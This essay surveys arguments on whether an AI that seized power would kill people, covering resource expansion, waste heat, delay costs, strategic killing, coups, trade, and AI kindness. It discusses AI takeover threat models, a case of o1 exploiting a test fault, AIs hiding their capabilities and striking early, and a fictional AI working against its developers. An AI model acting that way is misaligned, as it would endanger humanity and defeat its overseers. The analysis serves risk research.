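Without survey figures for the probability of death given takeover, estimates have to rest on arguments about what an AI would do with its power. The simplest case is an indifferent AI, which places no value, positive or negative, on human survival. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares explains why he expects such an AI to kill people even though it has no wish to harm them.

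### Death as a by-product

The argument starts from the fact that energy and materials help with almost any goal. Yudkowsky and Soares point out in *Wouldn't AI only care about the digital realm?*, a page on their book's website, that our ancestors evolved no particular interest in what lies a hundred metres underground, yet people dig giant pit mines because they want things made of metal. Similarly, an AI that cared only about proving theorems would want computers, and computers need metal, power and cooling.

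Soares then considers the energy an AI could get from living things. He recalls, from an old calculation he didn't recheck, that burning a square metre of the biosphere yields about ten times as much energy as collecting sunlight over a square metre for a day. If so, the whole biosphere holds roughly ten days' worth of the sunlight that reaches Earth. The Sun gives off that much energy, in all directions, in less than a thousandth of a second.

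That makes the biosphere seem barely worth using, but Soares replies that the AI can use both the biosphere and the Sun. Burning the biosphere is worthwhile if it yields more energy than the AI uses to get it. People would also die if the AI left the biosphere alone but took the Sun's light.

People need food, breathable air and a narrow range of temperatures, and they would die if an AI's industry took those away. Soares told the podcast Clearer Thinking that when an AI uses the world's resources for its own ends and doesn't care about people, "we tend to die as a side effect". His argument doesn't depend on an AI hunting people for their atoms. Yudkowsky's best-known line is that people are "made of atoms which it can use for something else", and a commenter on one of his later essays reasonably objected that the atoms in a human body are hardly worth a fight, because other raw materials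 are abundant and almost as good. Soares's second argument, that people might build a rival AI, is about conflict rather than resources.

The argument assumes that the AI keeps wanting more. An AI content with a few solar panels might never disturb anyone. Yudkowsky gives several reasons not to expect such an AI in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, an essay first posted on Twitter. One is that if a company's AI escaped into the woods with one solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would call it a failure and build another.

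He also describes a hacking exercise that OpenAI set for its model o1 in 2024. The program o1 had to break into failed to start because of a fault in the test. The model searched the network, found a second fault, and used it to start the program with a command that printed the answer. This is evidence that training on hard problems makes AI models persistent. But o1 was persisting at a single assigned task, so the exercise provides little evidence about whether it would seek a star's worth of energy afterwards.

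A third reason is that if training leaves an AI with a hundred different goals, at least one of them could probably always benefit from a little more energy. Redwood Research is less sure that every AI would want to expand quickly, since some might dislike change, but thinks this makes little difference to the outcome. People could still die as a side effect of whatever the AI did instead. And if several AIs held power, one that wanted to expand would be enough to cause the same outcome, unless the others stopped it.

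### Dyson shells and waste heat

A Dyson shell, or Dyson sphere, is a hypothetical set of structures around a star that captures most of the star's energy. It would probably be a swarm of separate collectors, because a solid shell would be nearly impossible to build and maintain, according to *Viability of a Dyson Swarm as a Form of Dyson Sphere* (2021).

Soares expected the Earth to freeze once an AI had enclosed the Sun. He and Yudkowsky later wrote, in *To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, that infrared radiation from the collectors would cook the Earth unless the AI aimed it carefully. Overheating seems more likely for a shell inside Earth's orbit, because the collectors would have to radiate the energy they absorbed, and some of that heat would reach the Earth. In either case, plants would get almost no light.

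Leaving a gap for the Earth is possible but takes some effort. Collectors closer to the Sun orbit faster than the Earth, so a gap between them would not stay lined up with the Earth by itself. *The photovoltaic Dyson sphere* (Peters, 2025) found that life on Earth could survive only if the sphere was larger than Earth's orbit, and even then the Earth would get warmer. A partial sphere at 2.13 times Earth's distance from the Sun could generate 4% of the Sun's power and warm the Earth by less than 3°C. But catching the same amount of light there takes about 4.5 times as much collector area as at Earth's distance. An indifferent AI wouldn't choose the outer orbit to protect the Earth, though it might choose it anyway because solar panels work better when they are cool.

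The Earth would probably become uninhabitable long before anyone finished a Dyson shell. Christiano made this point in a reply to Soares's post, where he called the damage that rapid industrialisation would do to the climate both much more important than the Dyson shell and easier to believe. The physics of waste heat supports him. Nearly all the energy that industry uses ends up as heat, however clean the source. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, give a simple formula for the warming:

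ΔT/T₀ = (1 + 4Q/((1 − A)S))^(1/4) − 1

Here ΔT is the warming and T₀ is the present average temperature, 288 kelvin (15°C). Q is the waste heat per square metre of the Earth's surface, now about 0.04 watts. S is the strength of sunlight above the atmosphere (1,360 watts per square metre), and A is the share of sunlight that the Earth reflects, about 0.3. The table applies the formula to three levels of warming that Balbi and Lingam discuss.

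| Warming | Likely effect | Waste heat (watts per square metre) | Energy use compared with today | Doublings from today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6°C | Possible worldwide collapse of biodiversity | 20 | 500 times | 9 |
| 12°C | Large areas too hot for humans and most other mammals | 42 | 1,000 times | 10 |
| 42°C | Earth starts to lose its oceans | 172 | 4,300 times | 12 |

Using the Sun's entire output would take about 44 doublings of energy use. If energy use on Earth doubled every year, large areas would be too hot for people after ten years, 34 years before the AI used all of the Sun's power. At 12°C of warming (second row), mass death would not have to mean extinction, because some people could survive in the coldest regions. With yearly doublings, though, the oceans would be at risk (third row) only about two years later.

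Balbi and Lingam were thinking of ordinary economic growth, which would take centuries to produce this much heat. They regard the formula as an underestimate, because it leaves out other changes to the climate. But solar power on the ground adds less heat than nuclear power or fossil fuels, and industry in space needn't heat the Earth at all. An AI could therefore keep the Earth habitable by moving its industry into space early. An indifferent AI would do this only if it was also the fastest way to grow or the way that used the fewest resources. It might instead stay and use the oceans, which Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI to boil off as coolant for its computers.

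### Earth's share of the sunlight

A common reply is that the Solar System is so large that an AI would have no need of the Earth. Earth's share of the sunlight is indeed tiny. The Earth blocks a disc of light with area πR², where R is its radius, about 6.4 million metres. By the time sunlight reaches the Earth's distance d, about 150 billion metres, it has spread out over a sphere with area 4πd². The Earth's share is therefore

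πR²/(4πd²) = R²/(4d²) = (6.4 × 10⁶)²/(4 × (1.5 × 10¹¹)²) ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

or about one part in 2.2 billion. (The book's website gives this fraction correctly, but the percentage beside it is a hundred times too large.)

People need only a small part of that light. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people use 800 gigawatts, or roughly four millionths of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Growing their food takes far more energy than the food contains, but even a thousand times those 800 gigawatts would be less than 1% of Earth's sunlight.

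Yudkowsky compares asking an AI to leave a gap in its shell around the sun, so that sunlight reaches Earth, to asking the luxury-goods billionaire Bernard Arnault for $77.18. That sum is the same fraction of Arnault's $170 billion fortune as Earth's share of the sun's light, and he would not send it to a stranger just because he could afford it.

The comparison addresses one step in an argument that Yudkowsky attributes to effective accelerationists, who want AI development to go faster. They infer from the size of the Solar System that an AI would leave the Earth alone. But an AI that leaves a gap for Earth's sunlight has slightly less energy for everything else it wants, so it needs some reason to leave one. Arnault could easily buy a $77 cookie, but he would do so only if he wanted it. Even if he gave $77 to causes at random, his money would run out after about 2.2 billion gifts, and there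 are far more things than that he could spend it on. People also couldn't count on buying the sunlight, because the law of comparative advantage doesn't guarantee that an AI gains more from trading with people than from taking what they have.

Several commenters replied that Arnault does give money away. One put his donations at around $100 million, which is about 0.06% of his fortune and well over a million times $77. Someone who predicted he would spare a little for the less fortunate would have been right. Another commenter thought the essay misdescribed the request, since people would only be asking to keep something they already have. A third recalled that an earlier version of the essay used Bill Gates and answered this objection by saying that Gates gives to causes he cares about, which don't include a stranger who wants $77.

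Arnault's donations show that someone with even a mild concern for others may spend far more than a billionth of his wealth on it. The comparison therefore rebuts the argument from size, as intended, but it doesn't show how likely an AI is to care about people.

### The cost of delay

Lost sunlight is probably not the main thing an AI would give up by sparing people. The Earth receives 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's output, but an AI that spread through space could eventually use far more than one star. Ord (2021) estimates in *The Edges of Our Universe* that about 20 billion galaxies are within reach, containing at least 10²¹ stars. The sunlight that falls on the Earth is less than one part in 10³⁰ of those stars' combined output.

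The Sun would matter more at the start, when the AI had no other star. But even then, leaving a gap for sunlight to reach the Earth would barely slow it down. If a project needed ten years of the Sun's full output, losing the Earth's share would delay it by about a seventh of a second.

Protecting the Earth itself would take longer. The AI would build its first factories there, and to keep the planet habitable it would have to limit their heat, leave the oceans alone and move to space before that was the fastest option. Each of these would delay its first ships to other galaxies. The expansion of the universe keeps carrying galaxies out of reach, so the AI would reach fewer of them if it started later.

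Ord's work gives a rate for this loss. The reachable region is a sphere with a radius of 16.5 billion light years, and the radius shrinks by about one light year per year. Volume depends on the cube of the radius, so the proportional loss of volume is three times the proportional loss of radius:

3 × 1/(16.5 billion) ≈ 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ per year

Ord rounds this to one part in five billion, or about three galaxies a year. The table uses his rounded figure.

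| Delay | Share of reachable resources lost |
|---|---|
| One day | 1 part in 1.8 trillion |
| One month | 1 part in 60 billion |
| One year | 1 part in 5 billion |
| Five years | 1 part in 1 billion |

Christiano guessed that keeping the Earth liveable enough for people would delay an AI by something "more like a month than a year". He estimated that the AI could gain between one trillionth and one billionth of total resources as extra by killing everyone. At Ord's rate, an AI loses a fifth of a billionth of the total for each year of delay, so this range corresponds to delays from under two days to five years, and a month falls well inside it. Redwood Research thinks the delay would probably be under a month and very likely under a year, and that the AI would lose "well less than one billionth" of the resources, which also agrees with Ord's rate.

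Christiano and Redwood Research both guessed the length of the delay, which is the argument's weak point. But the conclusion doesn't depend much on that guess, because the delay would have to last five years, rather than a month, before the loss reached a billionth. Christiano also thought that MIRI's view, in which AI systems develop extremely fast, implies a delay of hours or days. If so, sparing people would delay the AI least in the scenarios that MIRI considers most likely.

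The rate is fairly reliable. It assumes that the expansion of the universe will keep accelerating, as the standard model of cosmology predicts. The proportional loss is nearly the same for ships travelling at anywhere from 2% to 100% of the speed of light. Ord used the rate to argue that humanity need not hurry to leave, since a year's delay would be worthwhile if it made success even one part in five billion more likely. A patient AI with any reason to keep people alive could make the same calculation.

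A month's delay would matter far more to an impatient AI. If it valued each year 5% less than the year before, it would lose about 0.4% of everything it cared about by waiting a month, more than two hundred million times the figure in the table. A month could also be decisive if several AIs were racing one another. And even though a month's delay loses only a tiny share of the total, that share is about a quarter of a galaxy, which is still large in absolute terms.

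### Leaving the Earth intact, building shelters or keeping uploads

An AI would not have to preserve the Earth to keep people alive. Redwood Research ranks three ways of sparing people by how much the AI would have to give up.

| Option | What the AI would have to do | Cost as a share of reachable resources |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the Earth intact | Protect the climate, the oceans and the Earth's sunlight while its industry grows | Probably under one billionth |
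| House people in shelters | Build and supply sealed habitats, but use the rest of the Earth freely | Less than leaving the Earth intact, more than keeping uploads |
| Keep only uploads | Scan people's brains and store or run the copies | Around one trillionth, possibly less |

At Ord's rate, an AI would lose a trillionth of the resources it could reach by delaying less than two days. An AI willing to give up only that much might scan everyone and then destroy the Earth. Redwood Research counts such an upload as a death unless the person agreed to it or would accept it on reflection.

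An AI that put people in shelters could choose how many to save. A shelter for a thousand people would prevent extinction even if nearly everyone else died. Preventing extinction could therefore take far fewer resources than preventing mass death, and an AI with a very weak preference for human survival might do only the first. This is one reason to expect extinction to be less likely than mass death if AI takes over.

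### Where the two sides agree

Redwood Research and Soares disagree about how likely people are to survive a takeover, but they agree that an indifferent AI would kill everyone. If AI systems had effectively all power and no reason to keep people alive, Redwood Research expects that everyone would die, probably as a by-product of industrial expansion. They also agree that keeping people alive would take very little of an AI's resources. Yudkowsky and Soares write that keeping humanity happy would be "a negligible expense for an AI that wanted this".

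Soares acknowledged in the comments on his post that the argument doesn't show by itself that everyone will die, because it also requires that the AI not care about people. Christiano thought that whether an AI would care was the main question and that the post had hardly addressed it. He argued that if sparing people took a billionth of an AI's resources or less, even a tiny preference for or against human survival would affect its decision more than the resources it would gain by killing them. He thought an AI might have no such preference and kill people incidentally, but he considered this less likely than deaths from wars between AIs, from the takeover itself, or from an AI that wanted something incompatible with human survival.

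## Whether people are more useful to an AI alive or dead

An AI that gives no weight to human survival may still have practical reasons to kill people or to keep them alive. People can resist a takeover, but they also run the mines, power stations and chip factories that an AI would depend on at first. As the AI grows stronger, people become less dangerous and less useful to it, so its reasons for killing or sparing them depend largely on whether they stop being a threat before they stop being useful. Redwood Research thinks a takeover could kill most people or almost nobody, even before any industrial expansion begins.

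### Removing a threat

Soares argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that humanity alone might stand no chance against a superintelligence, but that people might build a second one that could be a problem for the first. The first AI could try to monitor everyone and shut such projects down, but Soares thinks killing people would be much easier, because they would do their best to evade it.

But an AI could stop people from building a rival without killing them. Powerful AI takes advanced chips and a lot of electricity to build, so controlling the data centres and chip factories could be enough. One commenter on Soares's post doubted that monitoring would be hard, arguing that several superintelligent police AIs per person would add little to the resources needed to keep that person alive. Christiano thought that even a moderately advanced civilisation could keep the chance of serious trouble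 from people far below one in a billion by using far less than a trillionth of its resources. The motive to kill people to prevent a rival AI is therefore strongest early on, before the AI controls the hardware or can monitor everyone.

An AI might also kill people to win power. Christiano suggested that a weak AI might threaten people to make them back down, and then carry out its threats. An AI that had taken only part of the world might kill most people to hold on to what it had. Redwood Research notes that having many rogue AIs in different situations makes it more likely that at least one would benefit from killing on a huge scale, even if most would not. Failed takeover attempts would add to the deaths, so precautions that only postponed a takeover could still save lives by preventing some of those attempts.

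These motives rarely require killing everyone. In the discussion under Redwood Research's notes, one commenter asked whether an AI would improve its odds of success by killing 90% of people instead of 30%. The people best placed to stop a takeover probably work in armies, governments and AI companies. Survivors on a remote island would pose little threat. They might eventually rebuild civilisation and make a new AI, but the first AI would be far stronger by then.

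Another commenter suggested that provoking a nuclear war might be an AI's easiest route to power. Redwood Research replied that such a war would probably kill less than a quarter of humanity. That could still mean more than a billion deaths, so strategic motives are a better reason to expect mass death than extinction.

### Why a weaker AI may kill more people

If killing most people halved the risk that a takeover fails, an AI with a 40% risk of failure could raise its chance of success by 20 percentage points. An AI with a one-in-a-billion risk would raise its chance by only one in two billion, so almost any reason to keep people alive would outweigh the benefit. Redwood Research and Christiano both think weaker AIs are more likely to kill on a large scale.

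Mutual fear could make conflict between people and an AI more likely. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) describes a game in which people either trust an AI or try to shut it down, and the AI either cooperates or fights. If the AI has no net incentive to fight, peace is stable, but so is a conflict in which each side attacks because it expects the other to. If the AI does have a net incentive to fight, conflict is the only stable outcome.

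Goldstein (2025) argues in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* that two standard causes of war are especially likely between AI and humanity. One is poor information about the other side, because AI capabilities are hard to measure and AI systems hard to interpret. The other is that it is difficult to make promises that will bind later.

Mohseni (2026) argues in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* that an AI whose power is growing can't credibly promise to keep today's terms once it is stronger. This gives people a reason to stop it while they can, even if a lasting deal would leave both sides better off. But if people would stop any AI they knew to be highly capable, a capable AI has a reason to hide its abilities, whatever its aims. It may also have a reason to strike early, when it could not yet win without mass killing.

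One commenter argued that gradual takeovers would be the deadliest, which is a difficulty for people who expect AI to improve gradually. An AI only slightly smarter than humanity as a whole would be vulnerable to missiles, sabotage and rival AIs, so it would benefit from killing nearly everyone. It could safely leave people alive only if it had leapt far ahead of them, which Redwood Research considers unlikely.

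According to one reply, a gradual takeover also lets an AI wait. Killing huge numbers of people early would provoke a stronger response and make the outcome less predictable, while an AI that waited could keep gaining control until it no longer needed to kill anyone. How deadly a gradual takeover is therefore depends on whether the AI can wait. It might not be able to if its developers were about to replace it or a competing AI was close to catching up.

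### What an AI needs people for, and for how long

A patient AI would also get more use out of people. The table lists the main practical reasons to keep them alive.

| Reason | When it expires | Whom it protects |
|---|---|---|
| People build and maintain the AI's hardware | When robots can do all the work, including making more robots | The workers the AI needs and those who support them |
| Human allies help the AI to gain or hold power | When the AI can enforce its rule with machines | The allies and anyone they insist on protecting |
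| Mass killing would provoke a desperate response | When people can no longer do the AI serious damage | Nearly everyone |
| People are a source of information about humanity | When the AI has recorded what it wants to know | Perhaps a small sample |

An AI could depend on people for its hardware for a long time. A robot that can assemble other robots still needs metals, chips and electricity, so people remain necessary until machines can run the whole supply chain. People may still be valuable for the information they hold after that, but an AI could store brain scans and let the people die. It might also keep people, or copies of them, in case aliens would trade something for them.

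An AI's fear of a desperate response protects the most people. If people can shut down data centres, an AI has a reason not to start a fight it might lose, but it also has a reason to get rid of the people once it is confident of winning.

Even when an AI needs workers, it may not need many. Mohseni shows that if an AI can get the same help from any of several groups, the groups undercut one another until each gets no more than it would without a deal. An AI that needed ten million technicians would have a reason to keep them and their suppliers alive, but that reason wouldn't extend to the billions of other people.

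Mohseni cites Matthew Barnett's argument that an AI that no longer needs people also has less reason to harm them. Mohseni agrees that people would keep what they had if the AI could get everything it wanted elsewhere. But an AI pursuing industrial expansion would want their land and energy.

### The comparison with coups

Human coups are some evidence that seizing power need not involve much killing. De Bruin (2019), in *Will there be blood?*, analysed 377 coup attempts between 1950 and 2017 and reports that just under half caused any deaths. Deadly attempts typically kill only a small fraction of the country's people. Redwood Research found this moderately persuasive, and guesses that an AI takeover would itself kill about a quarter of people on average if industrial expansion doesn't cause extinction.

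Two of De Bruin's findings fit the idea that challengers kill fewer people when they are strong and their strength is well understood. Coups led by senior officers are less bloody than those led by junior officers and enlisted men, perhaps because senior officers command more of the army. Coups against military regimes are less violent than coups against civilian dictatorships, partly because military rulers can better judge whether a coup will succeed. If Goldstein is right that people and AI systems will struggle to judge each other's strength, an AI takeover would lack this second reason for being less violent.

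Commenters objected that coup leaders want a country to rule, so killing its people would leave them with less to rule. An AI may have no use for subjects. One reply was that rulers who live off mineral wealth need few of their citizens, yet coups are surprisingly bloodless. Another commenter answered that these rulers need foreign buyers for their minerals, and that other countries have imposed sanctions on regimes for killing even a few thousand people. An AI that was about to control the whole world wouldn't have to worry about sanctions.

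The comparison with coup leaders seems fair for as long as an AI depends on human soldiers, officials and trading partners, because a massacre could turn them against it. But coup leaders never reach the point where machines could replace these people, so the comparison provides little reassurance about what an AI would do once it reached that point.

### AI 2027's race ending

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) is a detailed story about how AI might develop, with two endings. In the "race" ending, a US company keeps using an AI despite signs that it is working against its developers, and the AI designs a more powerful successor to serve its own aims.

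In December 2027 the successor is a trusted adviser to the US government. It could plausibly launch a coup, but people could probably still "pull the plug", so it gains influence through good advice and political favours. In 2028 workers move into new industrial zones to build its factories, and it directs them through their phones and glasses. By the end of the year the factories make a million robots a month. On its own, this robot economy would double about once a year, and trade with the human economy makes it grow faster.

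In one ending of AI 2027, the American AI and its Chinese rival create a joint successor in 2029 to serve both their interests, and people realise they are obsolete. They live in luxury, and many conclude that the AI must be safe because it could overpower them and hasn't. By early 2030 the AI's industry has filled the special economic zones and much of the ocean. The AI builds around people for about three months, then decides they are too much of an obstacle and kills nearly all of them within hours. Its drones kill the few survivors, and its robots store scans of the victims' brains.

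| Date in the story | What people could still do | What mass killing would have done for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| December 2027 | Probably shut the AI down | Risked the whole takeover |
| 2028 | Build factories and supply materials | Cost it much of its workforce |
| Late 2029 | Very little, apart from some niche trade | Made almost no difference to its hold on power |
| Mid-2030 | Get in the way | Freed the remaining land for industry |

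A reply under Redwood Research's notes also concluded that killing people at the end barely affected the AI's chances of taking over, and that killing them earlier would have hurt those chances. The story is therefore a poor example of an AI killing people in order to take over. People survive the takeover and die because of industrial expansion, about two and a half years after their last realistic chance to regain control.

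The ending also depends on Kokotajlo and colleagues' assumption that the first rogue AI has almost no concern for people's preferences. That AI designs the successor to serve itself. The story illustrates what such an AI might do, but it is not evidence that a real one would be so indifferent.

### Trading with ants

Grace (2023), in *We Don't Trade With Ants*, argues that ants could do useful work for people, such as cleaning pipes, chasing away other insects or carrying glue into tiny cracks, and that people can't get most of this work out of them by force. Grace therefore thinks people misunderstand why we don't trade with ants when they give the common reply "we don't trade with ants" to the suggestion that a powerful AI might trade with people instead of killing them.

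Ants would also be cheap to hire. Grace estimates that a colony of a million eats about two kilograms of food a day, or roughly $3 worth of sugar. For $5 a day it could probably clear the crumbs from the floor of a small cafeteria, while a human cleaner in the US charges around $35 an hour. But people can't tell ants what to do or promise to pay them, so they don't hire them. Even an agreement to spare the ants if they left a house would benefit both sides.

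AI systems can talk to people, so communication isn't an obstacle. Grace accepts that AI will probably someday be able to do everything people do, but doubts that this must happen as soon as AI becomes very powerful. People might remain useful for some niche tasks for a while.

Soares, writing partly in reply, argues that a capable enough AI would take people apart once it could rearrange their atoms into a better trading partner, or into a machine that didn't need payment. He says people keep cows partly because they can't yet turn the same matter into anything more useful, and that the number of cows may collapse if laboratories learn to grow good meat.

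Grace and Soares are mostly discussing different periods. Grace gives a good reason to think that a large gap in intelligence doesn't rule out trade while people can still do something useful. Soares is discussing what happens when an AI has a better use for whatever keeps people alive.

### What comparative advantage guarantees

The law of comparative advantage, which goes back to the economist David Ricardo, appears to offer more hope. It shows that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. In MIRI's essay about sunlight, Yudkowsky gives an example with two imaginary countries that each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns.

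| | Freedonia | Sylvania |
|---|---|---|
| Hours to make 10 hot dogs | 6 | 10 |
| Hours to make 15 buns | 4 | 10 |
| Total hours without trade | 26 | 50 |
| Total hours with trade | 25 | 45 |

With trade, Freedonia makes 60 buns and 15 hot dogs, and Sylvania makes 45 hot dogs. Freedonia then swaps 30 buns for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs, a rate of two buns per hot dog. In the time it takes to make one hot dog, Freedonia could make 2.25 buns but Sylvania only 1.5, so any rate between 1.5 and 2.25 buns per hot dog benefits both.

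The law of comparative advantage compares trade with what each country could do alone, so it assumes that both can refuse to trade. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* illustrates the problem with Ricardo's own example of England and Portugal. If a dictator of England conquered Portugal, it would still be efficient for each country to specialise, but the Portuguese would get only what the dictator chose to give them. An AI strong enough to take people's land, or to force them to work, would not need to offer them a deal.

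Even a voluntary deal may not pay enough to live on. Suppose a robot uses ten units of electricity to do what a person does in a day. An AI would pay the person at most ten units, and both would gain from a wage of nine if the person had nothing better to do. But if a day's food and shelter takes 50 units to provide, the person will starve. And if solar panels on the land that feeds the person would generate 60 units a day, the AI gains far more by taking the land than by hiring its owner.

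Having to supervise people further reduces their value to an AI. One commenter compared people working for a superintelligence to a toddler offering to cook dinner. Together with delays and mistakes, the need for supervision could outweigh the value of their work.

Economists who expect people to keep well-paid jobs often assume that AI will be scarce. Mohseni cites Noah Smith's argument that people could still earn good wages if the total amount of AI is limited, because AI would be used for more valuable work than their jobs. Smith makes an exception for a world where more energy allows more computing. In that world, starving people to run more AI could be profitable.

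Mohseni derives a condition for when trade can work. If an AI doesn't care about people, a deal can leave both sides better off than they would be without each other only if

θ < 1 − max(x̄, xₕ)

In the formula, θ is what the AI would produce without people, as a fraction of what it could produce with their full help. The share of resources that people need to live as well as they did before AI is xₕ, and x̄ is the share that keeps human workers and institutions running. Suppose the larger of the two is 5%. An AI that would produce 90% as much without people could leave them up to 10% of resources and be no worse off, so a deal is possible. An AI that would produce 97% as much would give up at most 3%, which isn't enough. The formula doesn't include the AI's overall power, so an AI could be vastly more capable than people and still trade with them if it depended on them enough.

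Keeping people alive would take far fewer resources than maintaining their old standard of living. If it took a billionth of an AI's resources, people would have to add only slightly more than a billionth to its output to be worth keeping alive. But the AI would also compare them with other uses of those resources, including building better workers.

Horses are the standard example of workers who became less useful alive than dead. The United States had almost 26 million horses and mules in 1920 and fewer than 3.4 million in 1958, after cars and tractors had replaced them. Marginal Revolution's *Does the theory of comparative advantage apply to horses?* (2012) quotes an account in which owners sent many draft horses to slaughter. Some of the decline may have come from owners breeding fewer animals instead of killing them.

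Tabarrok (2025), in *What About The Horses?*, answers readers who cited the history of horses against his claim that advanced AI won't make human labour worthless. *AGI Will Not Make Labor Worthless* lists three differences between people and horses. Engines could fully replace horses, but AI is not a perfect substitute for people. People can use new technology and capital to become more productive. They also own the AI systems and will spend part of the profits on things that other people make.

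These points are reasonable for an economy that people control, but much weaker after a takeover. People would no longer own the AI systems or decide how to spend the profits, and they would keep their tools and capital only if the AI let them. People might still be better than machines at some tasks, but perhaps only for a time.

Horses did not die out, and one commenter put the number in the United States today at about 6.65 million. Soares says they survived because some people care about horses and enjoy having them around.

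## Whether a misaligned AI would care about people at all

An AI that no longer needs people might still spare them because it cares about them, just as horses survived the tractor because some people are fond of horses. The AI wouldn't have to care very much, because sparing people would probably take less than a billionth of the resources it could reach. Christiano thinks an AI has a fair chance of caring that much even if its developers failed to give it the aims they intended. Soares and Yudkowsky think this is very unlikely.

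### The argument from human kindness

Christiano made his case in a 2023 exchange with Soares on LessWrong. He used "kindness" narrowly to mean caring about what any existing weaker creatures want. He measured it by the share of its resources an agent would use to help those creatures get what they want. Soares preferred to call this "pseudokindness" because he thought "kindness" had too many other associations.

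Christiano argued that people care a little about what cows themselves want, apart from enjoying having them around, and that we kill them because it gets us something else we want. He thought humanity would spend much more than a millionth of its resources on the wishes of whatever weak creatures it met. World output is roughly $100 trillion a year, so a millionth of it is $100 million and a trillionth is $100. In a comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, he listed causes on which most societies would spend much more than that, such as protecting the environment, helping aliens, treating fictional characters well and respecting gods that people are fairly sure don't exist.

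An AI that wouldn't spend even a trillionth of its resources on people would therefore be at least a million times less kind than humans, the only species as intelligent as we are that anyone has observed. Christiano understood Soares and Yudkowsky to be about 90% sure that AI systems would be that unkind, and he asked what they thought made humans so unusual.

He also argued that a mind with many unrelated preferences has many chances to be kind. Suppose an AI has n independent preferences, and each has a probability p of being a kind one. The probability that at least one of them is kind is

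P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If an AI has 1,000 independent preferences and each has a one-in-1,000 chance of being kind to people, the probability that at least one is kind is 63%. That preference might control only a thousandth or a millionth of the AI's resources, but either share is far more than a billionth. The weak point of this estimate is the chance assigned to each preference, which nobody knows how to measure. If that chance is one in a million, the probability drops to 0.1%. The probability would also be low if the preferences were closely related, for example because they all served one overriding goal.

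Christiano's third point was that selection hardly acts against such a small preference. Evolution and AI training both tend to remove traits that make an agent perform worse, but spending a billionth of one's resources on others barely affects performance. By the same reasoning, neither process would favour such a preference for its own sake. He accepted that whether a mind ends up with one depends mostly on quirks in how its preferences form.

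One commenter objected that people spend far more on eating animals than on protecting them. This is consistent with Christiano's argument, because people value meat at much more than a billionth of their income, but it shows that slight caring gives no protection once killing is worthwhile for other reasons. Another commenter thought Christiano overestimated human kindness, which has often not extended to outsiders at all. Millions of ordinary people have gone along with genocide. An AI that inherited human attitudes could also inherit this lack of kindness toward outsiders, and it might see people as outsiders.

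### Generalising from one species

Christiano considered several versions of the objection that he was inferring too much from humans, who are a single example. One is that he committed the Texas sharpshooter fallacy, named after a man who fires at a barn and then paints a target around the hole. Someone who concluded that AI systems will probably like art because people do would be making this mistake, since they picked art only because people like it. Christiano thought kindness was different, because any species about to build a powerful AI would want to know whether the AI would kill it, and so would ask about kindness whether or not it was kind itself.

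This answers the charge of bias, but it still leaves only one example. Christiano replied that the opposing view, that kindness is rare among possible minds, has no examples to support it. That view is a guess about how minds form, and he thought a single observation counted for at least as much. In Soares's paraphrase of the argument, having seen kindness once, we might start with a 50% chance of seeing it again. Details of human history might reduce that to 10%, but they shouldn't reduce it to 0.1%.

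Human kindness may be weak evidence about AI, because humans evolved while developers train AI systems. By Christiano's account, Yudkowsky thought perhaps 5% of alien species would be kind but almost no AI systems would be. Christiano didn't see why the two processes should differ so much. People became kind without anyone trying to make them so, and an AI could likewise be kind even if developers failed to align it. Human kindness to strangers may be a misdirected instinct for helping relatives, but training could misdirect an AI in a similar way. Developers also reward AI systems for doing things people like and for appearing kind, and the systems learn partly by imitating people.

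### Why human kindness may be an accident

Soares wrote in *But why would the AI kill us?* that making an AI care a tiny bit is "almost as hard as the entire alignment problem". Soares thinks the difficulty lies in what the AI cares about, so aiming for a tiny amount of caring instead of a large amount makes the problem only slightly easier. The AI's preference must be for actual people, and it must stay that way after the AI has become far more capable and reconsidered its own goals.

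He referred readers to two older ideas. The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any goal is compatible with any level of intelligence, so a very intelligent AI need not be kind. The fragility of value thesis holds that a future can be terrible if it lacks just one thing people value. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, a page on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that shares every human value except the love of novelty, and so repeats the same "best" day forever. People are still alive in that future, so the fragility of value is a better reason to expect an existential catastrophe than to expect everyone to die.

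Soares's essay *niceness is unnatural* argues more directly against expecting an AI to be kind. Kindness helped our ancestors form alliances, but an agent could also form them by building a reputation for honesty, letting others inspect its mind or merging with its allies completely. Even an agent that adopted some of its allies' aims would have to settle how far to adopt them, how long to be patient and how to guard against cheats. Soares thinks a mind very different from ours would settle these details differently, and that the result would probably not be what people call niceness.

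Empathy may depend on how human brains work. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest in *Human Values Are Contingent* that our ancestors predicted one another's behaviour by using their own brains as a model. That would explain why we wince when we see someone drop a rock on their toe. An AI doesn't start with a humanlike brain, so it has to learn about people as something unlike itself, and it could predict their pain perfectly without feeling anything similar.

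Yudkowsky and Soares add several other accidents that they think led humans to care about strangers. Friendship, romantic love and family love blurred into general goodwill when human brains were too simple to work out alliances by explicit reasoning. Aliens better at arithmetic might have calculated that one relative shared 50% of their ancestry and another 12.5%, and never developed a feeling of kinship that could extend to strangers. Yudkowsky and Soares also think the Christian belief that God made all people helped to end slavery, and that people might not have reached the same moral view without it. They would be sad but not shocked if only 1% of alien species cared about outsiders. In *Maybe no matter what goal you train on, you get kindness out?*, they also doubt that evolution would reliably make primates kind if it ran again.

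In his reply to an earlier version of this list, Christiano thought that the many causes of human kindness were a reason to expect kindness in other minds too. If ten accidents each made people a little kinder, other minds would probably have their own accidents that made them a little kinder.

Suppose there are ten such factors, and a given mind has an independent 50% chance of having each one. If any one factor is enough for slight caring, all but one mind in 1,024 would care slightly, whereas only one in 1,024 would if all ten were required. Christiano thought each factor on Yudkowsky's list adds to the chance of slight caring, and nothing in the list shows that a mind would need them all. He said this sort of argument might bring that chance down to 50% or somewhat lower, but that a figure near zero "seems like a joke".

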